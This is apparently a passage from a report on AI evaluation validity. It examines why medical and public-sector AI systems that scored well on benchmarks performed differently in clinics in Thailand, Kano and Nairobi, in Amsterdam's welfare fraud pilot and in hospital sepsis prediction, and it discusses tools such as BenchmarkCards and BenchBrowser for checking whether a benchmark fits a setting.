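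In another simulation, *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians did better than language models. Both questioned the same simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The physicians diagnosed 29 of 60 difficult cases correctly, 13 more than the AI. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after about five turns and was right only 25% of the time. The two studies used different cases and systems, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows that AI beats doctors at simulated diagnosis in general.

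Many patients also want something other than a diagnosis. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined 171 questions from 73 people having Mohs surgery, a treatment for skin cancer. It argues that a reply can be medically correct and still unhelpful if the assistant doesn't know enough about the patient's situation. A case with a single correct diagnosis can't test for this problem.

### General problems and cultural ones

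The Oxford experiment found a large gap without any obvious language or cultural barrier. The participants lived in the UK and spoke English, and the scenarios used the British health system. Better translation or more diverse annotators wouldn't stop people from leaving out a symptom or choosing badly between suggestions, which are general problems of using advice.

Doctors have some of the same problems. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a related trade-off from an experiment in which 46 physicians assessed skin conditions and some of the model's answers were wrong.

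A few of the chatbots' errors did involve location. One chatbot gave a British participant part of a US phone number and told them to call "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. The five-point scale of services is also British, which may be one reason the models chose the right service only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario. Testing this would require a version of the experiment designed for another country.

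*Lost in Simulation* (2026) did vary the users' dialect and country, though the tasks weren't medical. Among people aged 18 to 34, AI agents succeeded 49.2% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 41.0% of the time with speakers of African American English. Differences between countries were smaller than those by dialect and age within the United States and weren't statistically significant. Success rates with simulated users were also closer to those with Standard American English speakers than to those with African American English speakers or Indian participants. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore miss more of the problems these two groups have.

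No medical study seems to have given speakers of different languages the same assistant and recorded what they decide. The tests in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, for example, put their medical questions directly to the models. Suppose a model names the right condition for 95% of English speakers and 80% of Zulu speakers, and half of those given the right answer in each group adopt it. The 15-point gap between the model's answers becomes a 7.5-point gap between the users' decisions. But if the Zulu replies are also harder to follow and only a quarter of the Zulu speakers given the right answer adopt it, the gap grows to 27.5 points.

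## What happened when tested systems were put to work in clinics, public agencies and moderation

In the Oxford experiment, each participant consulted a chatbot alone. In a clinic or welfare office, the outcome also depends on the equipment, the staff and what happens to the people a system flags. Researchers and journalists have followed how several systems performed in daily use after testing well.

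### Eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so its health ministry was interested in software that could check photographs of patients' eyes for this damage. In tests, such deep-learning systems had correctly identified more than 90% of patients who needed a specialist and more than 90% of those who didn't.

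Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's deep learning system. The system required high-quality images, which clinics with limited resources could not always produce. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that internet connections and the burden of travelling to a specialist also caused problems, and that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

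The good test results applied only to usable photographs. If a system is right about 95% of the photographs it grades but rejects one in five, then out of 100 patients, 76 get a correct result, four get a wrong one and 20 get none. A clinic manager might have expected 95 correct results.

The problem was largely organisational. Rejecting poor photographs was a sensible technical precaution, but the clinics had to refer every patient whose photograph the system rejected, including people with healthy eyes. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the remedy was to have specialists review the rejected photographs before anyone had to travel.

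*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system remained accurate in Thailand. Among 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, it detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. But regional specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the study couldn't show how much of their time the system would save. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists the effect on specialists' workload as an open question.

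### A sepsis warning based on billing codes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals want to catch early. Epic, which sells electronic medical record software, developed and validated a sepsis warning model on 405,000 patient encounters, then built it into that software.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports a ROC AUC of 0.63, where random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure.

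In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to show when, or whether, a patient had become septic. Using billing codes this way resembles using healthcare costs to measure need. Hospitals record billing codes to get paid, so a model can predict them well and still be of little use to a nurse who needs a timely warning.

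The definition probably doesn't explain everything. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, made when more than half of American hospitals were using Epic's tool. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Very ill patients' records may resemble those of septic patients, a technical difficulty that a better definition wouldn't remove. A hospital could estimate how much each problem contributes by scoring the model on the same patients under both definitions.

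### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people badly need. The city hoped a model called Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators while finding more of the applications with serious errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

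Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

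The developers then gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. After this change, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch people at equal rates. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

In 2023, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people instead of fewer, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction, and women and Dutch nationals now received more of the wrongful flags. Lighthouse Reports found that the same was true of applicants with children, a group the city hadn't checked.

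The city had assumed that a model that was fair on past investigations would be fair to new applicants. But the past cases involved only people the city had chosen to investigate, who may have differed from applicants in general. Chance could also have contributed to the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 100 of 800 women, for example, the women's rate would be 25% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women alike. The project's manager wanted another year of testing and conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

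Smart Check's failure to beat the caseworkers looks mainly technical, but a more accurate model would not have settled the political dispute over whether to use it. A year before the pilot, a council representing benefit recipients had told the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned that balancing the results for one characteristic could leave other groups exposed, and the finding about parents supports his warning.

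Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Caseworkers took the work back. The city's analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so cancelling the model left a similar bias in the existing process.

### Advice that health workers liked in Kano

Language models have matched general physicians on written tests and with simulated patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether a model could help community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers train for three years and are sometimes the main source of care in rural areas. Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

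1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan for tests and treatment.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient separately and decided on the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

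The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. After 95% of the consultations, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care, and all 19 who answered the question at the end of the study wanted to use it in future.

The physicians saw less benefit. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The advice did slightly reduce the share of plans that left out a necessary medicine, from 38% to 36%.

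The laboratory results show whether the advice directed tests to the right people. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom each plan included a test, along with the percentage who had symptoms and an abnormal result.

| Condition | Health worker alone | With the model's advice | Physician | Abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4 | 50.4 | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
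| Anaemia | 9.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 10.9 |

Health workers tested far too many people for malaria, at least in the dry season, and the advice helped a little. For the other two conditions, it led to more tests without finding many more cases. One of the 27 additional anaemia tests was positive. Testing 27 randomly chosen patients would have found about three cases, though the difference could be due to chance.

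Raman and colleagues use this study as an example of a failed outcome assumption, in this case that advice health workers like will lead to better decisions. Abaluck and colleagues also examined why the assumption failed. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those moved the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice.

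The health workers' notes were part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health workers' description of the patient with the physician's, the model gave better advice about tests. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. This suggests that the model also had a technical weakness, unless the physicians' notes were incomplete too. The physicians weren't a perfect standard either, since they failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia.

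The model's apparent benefit depended on who judged the plans. Three academic doctors reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, with two doctors per patient, and found that the share of plans with errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met those patients saw no significant improvement. The difference seems to come from patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the additional treatment more highly. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that particular patients were unlikely to keep taking the pills.

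In this experiment, no patient received treatment based on the model's advice. Abaluck and colleagues conclude in the version published by the World Bank that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The health workers knew their plans wouldn't be carried out. They would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, and the model might be more useful for the simpler cases they usually handle.

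### A safety net in Nairobi

On 30 January 2025, the day the Kano study began, the company Penda Health introduced a similar tool, AI Consult, at its clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the tool that Penda had already tried. In an audit of 100 visits, Penda's quality team rated 85 of the model's responses 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They also ignored much of the correct advice. The assumption that staff would use good advice had failed for organisational reasons, so Penda redesigned the tool.

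The new version checked every visit automatically. It showed a green tick if all was well, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Penda gave the model Kenyan treatment guidelines and information about local diseases, and stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have. When the advice came as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore ran the check each time the clinician finished a part of the notes.

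The alerts made little difference in the first month. Clinicians who saw them left serious problems uncorrected in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians without the tool, whose alerts Penda logged but didn't show. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. Among those with the tool, the rate fell to 20%.

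Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. During the first month, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

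These figures share some of the weaknesses of other human labels. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Only 29 of the 108 physicians were from Kenya. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

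Patients' reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Such reports may also be a poor measure of care, since patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere.

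A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics then measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. The two groups were spread differently across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate showed fewer failures with the tool. Its uncertainty range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

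The trial confirmed that the tool improved the notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used it. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 US cents lower per patient, while the model cost four cents per patient to run. But the tool made no clear difference to how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

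The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Penda also had regular audits and fairly high standards before the trial, so there was less to improve than at many clinics.

The improvement in notes should be treated with some caution because in Kano, reviewers who read the notes were more favourable than physicians who had met the patients. Nobody examined Penda's patients a second time, as physicians did in Kano. But the Kano reviewers read notes for only 59 patients, chosen because the physician had seen large potential harm or a large change between the plans, so their judgements may not be a good guide to Nairobi.

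Local adaptation probably contributed to Penda's better results, but it can't fully explain them. The Kano team had also tested its instructions extensively, particularly to avoid unnecessary laboratory tests, and the model still recommended too many. Penda's clinicians were treating real patients and received weeks of coaching, while the health workers in Kano wrote plans that nobody would carry out.

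Averages over thousands of visits can also miss rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician at Penda referred a child to a specialist after a prompt from AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The clinician said she would otherwise have sent the child home. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

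### Which cases become public

These cases can't show how often tested systems fail in use, because researchers and journalists don't choose them at random. Suppose 100 organisations install a system and it fails badly at ten of them. If half the failures become public but only one in 30 of the successes does, readers will hear about five failures and three successes.

The selection can also hide failures. Amsterdam tested its model for bias, ran a pilot before relying on it and released several versions in response to a public records request. Penda could log every alert and see what its clinicians did next. An organisation that does none of this may never notice that its system is failing, and outsiders will have little to investigate.

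Content moderation is harder to judge from public evidence, even though it affects far more people. Sap, Santy, Davani and their colleagues studied Perspective but did not track what publishers did with its scores. To find out whether moderators remove more harmless comments from speakers of a given dialect than from other people, researchers would need the moderators' decisions, including the comments they removed.

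## Checking whether an existing benchmark fits a setting

Amsterdam had to run a pilot to learn how Smart Check performed on new applications. Evaluators can find some mismatches between a test and its setting well before a pilot, by comparing the benchmark's documentation and questions with the people who will use the system. This takes little effort and puts no patients or applicants at risk.

### Records of who made a dataset

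In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, short descriptions of a language dataset that include whose language it contains and who labelled it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which apply to any kind of data and cover why someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) points out that both consist mostly of ordinary prose. A program can't easily search them, so a buyer with 50 candidate datasets would have to read 50 documents.

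Jain and colleagues' solution is Croissant-RAI, which extends Croissant, a standard file format for describing datasets. It adds 20 fields, including the instructions to annotators, the number of labels per item and the annotators' demographics. Their example entry for DICES-350 lists 57 women and 47 men, gives the number of annotators in each of five ethnic groups, and records that 49 of the 104 belonged to Generation Z. But the demographics entry leaves out that all the annotators lived in the United States, which a buyer in India would want to know first. The field also holds free text, so a program can find every dataset with a demographics entry but can't reliably pick out those with at least ten Hindi-speaking annotators.

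According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face carry Croissant metadata. This is little evidence that the datasets describe their annotators, because platforms like Hugging Face automatically generate only the core fields, such as name, licence and file structure. The makers of each dataset have to add the rest.

In 2026, the conference NeurIPS made some of the extra fields compulsory for new datasets, and it may reject submissions without them. Authors must describe known biases and limitations, and state which uses they have validated the data for and which they haven't. There is no separate compulsory field for annotator demographics, but the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* encourages authors to report annotators' location, language background and pay under other headings. Careful authors will do so, but a vague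 sentence about possible bias is probably enough to meet the requirement. The rule also doesn't cover the many older benchmarks still in use.

### The six questions on a BenchmarkCard

Even with a complete record of a dataset, a deployer still has to work out how the dataset differs from their own setting. Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, forms that put the two side by side. The benchmark's author answers a list of factual questions once, without having to anticipate who will use it. Each deployer then adds a column on whether the answers hold in their setting. The table shows a shortened card for the doctors' scenarios in the Oxford experiment.

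| Question | Author's answer | Does it hold for a patient chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Testing whether a model identifies conditions and the right service | Patients will use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partially, since patients leave out or misreport symptoms |
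| One message or a conversation? | One message | No, patients have a conversation |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, patients decide |
| What outcome is measured? | How often the model is right | No, the real outcome depends on what patients do |

The second, third and fourth questions concern task assumptions, and the last two concern outcome assumptions.

Raman and colleagues also filled in a card for using medical licensing exams to test whether a model can help hospital clinicians. Every assumption on both cards fails at least partially. That is probably accurate, but it makes the cards less useful for choosing between benchmarks. When a person acts on the system's output, the last two answers will be "no" for almost any benchmark, so a buyer has to choose based on the other answers.

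A card also doesn't show how much each mismatch matters. Raman and colleagues could divide the Oxford gap among the mismatches only because someone had already run the experiment. They consider the objection that the cards only record what practitioners know. They rightly reply that practitioners may know that patients write differently from doctors without knowing whether this matters more than the switch to a conversation. But practitioners can't find this out by filling in a card. They would need to analyse real messages, which is the next stage of the evaluation Raman and colleagues recommend.

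None of the six questions is about language, country or who decided which answers were correct. A deployer who wants to use a benchmark in another region has to add questions about all three.

### Moving a benchmark to another region

*Uplifting Human Decision Making in AI Evaluation by Automating Benchmark Validity Analysis* (ICML 2026) presents a framework for assessing whether a benchmark fits a particular use and population. It considers both because a benchmark may suit one use in a country but not another. The framework divides the benchmark into ontological, instance-level and representational components, and assesses each for inputs (what the system receives) and outputs (what it should produce), giving six dimensions.

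The three components are roughly the categories a test relies on, its individual items and the form those items take. For each dimension, the table gives an invented example of a problem that a charity in northern India might face if it used an American test of pregnancy advice.

| Component | Problem with the inputs | Problem with the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | No questions about illnesses that are common in India but rare in the US | The possible answers don't include seeing a village health worker |
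| Instance-level | One question assumes that the woman has private health insurance | One correct answer is to call 911 |
| Representational | No questions in Hindi typed in Latin letters | The scoring program can't read Hindi numerals |

Separating the problems is useful because they need different fixes. Translation could fix the questions' language, but not the insurance or the missing illnesses. A new answer key would replace 911 with the Indian emergency number, but someone would still have to write the missing questions.

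The paper's automated pipeline has language models judge each combination of benchmark, use and population on the six dimensions. The researchers validated it through studies with human experts and applied it to 24 combinations in five regions. They found that the way a benchmark was adapted affected its validity in systematic ways.

With about five combinations per region, the results can show what kinds of problem recur, but not how often benchmarks fail in any one region. Agreement with experts would show that the pipeline finds the same mismatches they do, but neither the pipeline nor the experts can determine how many points a model would lose because of them. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a translated benchmark can stand in for one written in the target language. Both tests exist, so researchers can answer this by comparing scores directly.

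### Searching the questions themselves

Descriptions of benchmarks can mislead even when they are honest. A "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku, as Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, remark. Their tool lets a practitioner describe a use in ordinary words and see the matching test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the description into three sample test questions in different formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. This found relevant items more reliably than searching with the description itself.
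2. A second model converts the samples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program finds the closest matches among about 70,000 benchmark items.
3. An LLM judge removes items that are obviously off topic.

A search takes about five seconds, so a practitioner can change one detail and compare the results. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the results relevant, compared with 74% for C++ and 10% for Go, another programming language. A model's high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of how well it writes Go.

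A poor result could also mean that the search missed items that exist. Diddee and colleagues partly ruled this out by repeating the comparison with an ordinary keyword search, which showed the same trends.

Diddee and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that are described as testing the same thing but rank models differently. On questions about the Hindu religion, models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test could drop almost to the bottom on related items from HellaSwag, a test of completing passages. Diddee and colleagues attribute this to the change in format and scoring. Another explanation is that the items test different knowledge. One of the HellaSwag items is from an article on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model could complete it sensibly without knowing much about the religion.

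Ten practitioners checked the tool's results, with three rating each item. For uses that practitioners had suggested, the raters gave items an average relevance of 0.70 out of 1, close to the judge's 0.67. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the raters' average was 0.58 and the judge's was 0.88. Diddee and colleagues trace that gap to a few descriptions that were too broad. The raters often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.10 to 0.29), though mostly about whether an item was relevant or only partially relevant.

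The judge rated 89% of the search results for broad subjects, such as law, at least partially relevant, but only 56% of those for specific tasks, such as advice on winter gardening. This is unfortunate, because most organisations install a system for a specific task. The tool also depends on benchmark makers publishing their items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they often publish too little evidence about individual items to support the way people interpret their scores.

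### An illustrative case: a maternal-health helpline in Hindi

This example is fictional, including the benchmarks and all the numbers. A charity in northern India wants an AI assistant to answer voice messages from pregnant women and new mothers, mainly to tell them when to seek care. It has found two benchmarks. Benchmark A has 1,000 American medical exam questions translated into Hindi, and Benchmark B has 300 questions that Indian midwives wrote in Hindi. The first six rows of the table use the BenchmarkCard questions, and the last three use questions the charity added.

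| Question | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | The helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Testing medical knowledge | Testing advice to pregnant women | Telling callers when to seek care |
| Who created the examples? | American examiners | 12 midwives | Callers and their relatives |
| All necessary information? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | One message | Usually several messages |
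| Is the output the final decision? | Yes | Yes | No, the caller decides, often with her family |
| What outcome is measured? | Correct options chosen | Points on a doctors' checklist | Whether women in danger reach care in time |
| Language and place | Formal Hindi, American healthcare | Standard written Hindi, Indian healthcare | Spoken Hindi with regional and English words |
| Who set the correct answers? | An American exam board | Three doctors at a Delhi hospital | Local clinicians would be the best judges |
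| Items on heavy bleeding after birth | 2 | 6 | A common reason for urgent calls |

Benchmark B is the better choice for the charity because of its purpose, authors and setting. Both benchmarks have the same weakness in the rows on the final decision and the outcome, so those rows don't affect the choice.

Both benchmarks also supply all the facts, so neither would show whether the assistant asks about headaches and blurred vision when a caller mentions only swollen hands. The charity could test this without involving callers by deleting an important detail from 50 of Benchmark B's questions and counting how often each model asks for it.

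The row on correct answers needs a closer look because doctors in Delhi may have marked "go to hospital tonight" as the right advice for a symptom that a village clinic could check in the morning. The difference matters to a woman who lives four hours from a hospital. A local midwife could review the answers to the most urgent questions in a day or two.

Six questions on heavy bleeding are too few to establish that a model is safe on that subject. A model that answers only 61% of such questions correctly would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all six right. The charity would need more questions on bleeding, or it could change the service to rely less on the model. Raman and colleagues suggest changing the set-up so that an assumption holds, for example by reminding patients to follow the advice. The charity could pass every caller who mentions heavy bleeding straight to a nurse,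 though the assistant would still have to recognise the caller's words for it.

Each step in an argument can be well supported even if the steps don't connect, as Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose the best model scores 95% on Benchmark B, and a study of a different helpline found that 80% of callers followed the nurses' advice. Multiplying the two figures to predict that 76% of callers will do the right thing would be a mistake, because neither figure covers callers who receive a chatbot's advice. The model was answering midwives' written questions, and the callers in the study were following a nurse they had spoken to.

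The charity can reasonably use Benchmark B to reject weak models, but even a score of 95% would justify only a trial with callers.

### A language model as the checker

Both BenchBrowser and the ICML pipeline rely on language models, which may lack the same information that a benchmark leaves out. If many women in a region return to their parents' home to give birth, a model without this information won't flag that a test has no questions about changing clinics late in pregnancy. Prompting the model in Hindi may not fix this. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of tests in Icelandic, cites research in which models tended to reproduce English-centred cultural assumptions even when prompted in other languages.

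A checker's overall accuracy can hide such failures. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more grammatical than the other. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, compared with 47% for a single person. Because only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, a checker that approved every pair would also have been right about 94.5% of the time. BLiMP tests grammar, not culture, but overall accuracy can mislead in the same way wherever faults are rare.

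Some projects combine models with human reviewers. For the Arabic tests in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), two models scored every item against a list of criteria. People then reviewed any item that either model scored below 7 out of 10 or that the two scored very differently. This process misses faulty items to which both models give similar, high scores, so a project should also have people review a random sample of the items that passed.

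*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen of them involved no human experts, and only one tested the LLM judge for bias related to race, gender or social status.

### What a document can't contain

*Whose Facts Count?* recommends that governments make a culturally responsive audit a condition for approving AI systems in multilingual settings. This would give benchmark makers and buyers a stronger reason to check whether a benchmark fits than voluntary documentation does. But buyers could mistake a certificate based on a desk check for evidence that the system helps people. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated BenchmarkCards and that the cards' effect on deployment is an open question.

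Even a perfect card would leave out how people will behave. The card for the Oxford scenarios correctly lists patients as the ones who make the final decision, but nobody could have predicted from it how well they would choose.

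## Testing with the people and in the places concerned

To find out how people will use a system, an evaluator has to involve some of them. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from least to most demanding. All five can test task assumptions, but only some can also test outcome assumptions about what people do with the output.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can test |
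|---|---|---|---|
| Community-written test items | Questions from people who might use the system | Scores on those questions | Whether a model that does well on standard questions also does well on users' own |
| Participatory evaluation | Users' views on what to test and what makes a good answer, often with their ratings | Scores by the users' standards | Task assumptions, and whether the scoring rule rewards what users value |
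| Structured user study | Recruited people doing set tasks with the system | Conversations and decisions | Task assumptions, and outcome assumptions under artificial conditions |
| Field test | Real users doing their own tasks in the setting of use | Logs, observations and results | Both kinds of assumption in that setting |
| Randomised trial | Two groups formed by chance, one with the system and one without | The difference in results between the groups | Whether the system itself changes the outcome |

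The costs of these methods overlap. The Oxford experiment was a user study, but with 1,298 participants it probably cost more than watching one clinic use a chatbot for a week. Waters, in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, describes the more realistic methods as trading control for authenticity. Everyone in the Oxford experiment worked from the same ten scenarios, so no group could do better just because its members had simpler illnesses. Researchers in a clinic can't control which illnesses people bring, but they can observe patients who are really ill.

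### Questions in eleven Indian languages

Samiksha, an evaluation of language models for India, combines the first two methods on a large scale. Microsoft ran it with Karya, a platform that pays people across India for data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to involve the public in governing AI. Pariksha, an earlier project with Karya, gathered 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models, according to Microsoft.

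For *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues first interviewed 14 civil-society organisations that work in health, law, finance or education, and drew the topics and the criteria for a good answer from those interviews. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, and language experts rejected any that read like a textbook. One question in Kannada is worded in a way that would be unlikely in a medical exam: the person asking has diabetes, doesn't feel like taking tablets and wants to know how to manage without them.

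Native speakers judged answers from 14 models, both one at a time and in pairs. They rated each single answer for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 3. From each pair, the speakers picked the better answer.

GPT-5 came last in the single ratings and second in the comparisons. Bhat and colleagues found its answers wordy, full of jargon and lacking in advice that suited India. The scoring rule may explain the rest of the difference between the two results. An answer lost one point for content if the rater ticked one fault, such as being too long, and two points for two or more faults. A long, thorough answer could therefore score badly alone and still be judged better than a short, vague one in a comparison. A charity choosing a model would have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5 from the two methods,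 even though native speakers judged the answers in both.

The single ratings also made the models look better than the comparisons did. The models averaged 2.57 out of 3, and only 0.25 points separated the best from the worst. But in the comparisons, people chose "both bad" 23.8% of the time and "both good" only 0.6% of the time.

In a pilot, workers found it hard to judge whether answers were factually correct, so the full version asked whether they would trust them. That is a reasonable question for people who aren't doctors or lawyers, but a convincing wrong answer could score well. The Oxford participants, after all, were barely better than chance at identifying the chatbots' correct suggestions.

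The models also had no information about where the user lived. Some answered Bengali questions as if the user were in Bangladesh, for example by recommending the payment service bKash to someone asking about an electricity bill. A company in Kolkata could probably prevent most of these mistakes by telling the model that its customers are in India. The test correctly identifies these mistakes, but it may overstate how often users of a finished product would see them.

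Bhat and colleagues also had four language models judge the answers, and the models' judgements differed significantly from the human ones. They trained the models to agree better with people but still recommend using them alongside human raters.

### Workers assess a factory assistant

In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Watkins, Moss and colleagues had workers at a manufacturing plant help evaluate an AI assistant they used. They conclude that the workers' knowledge of their own jobs gave a more nuanced and accurate picture of the assistant's performance and helped improve the assistant.

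Suppose a machine's manual says to reset it after a certain alarm, and an AI assistant repeats this. A benchmark based on the manual would mark the answer correct, but a technician might know that resetting the machine mid-batch ruins the batch.

The technician's objection is useful because it shows that the answer is bad, but it doesn't show how much output the factory would gain from a better assistant. To measure that, the factory would have to compare shifts with and without one. Employees may also hold back criticism if their manager chose the system, or exaggerate its faults if they fear for their jobs.

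### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines fixed prompts with tests by people. NIST (2024) argued in its plan for the pilot that scoring against a ground truth was irrelevant to measuring the accuracy of language models, because people use them in so many contexts. That goes too far, because some answers, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu, are wrong in any context.

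*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without giving away the plot. Each scenario stood for something more serious. A plot twist, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system shouldn't reveal.

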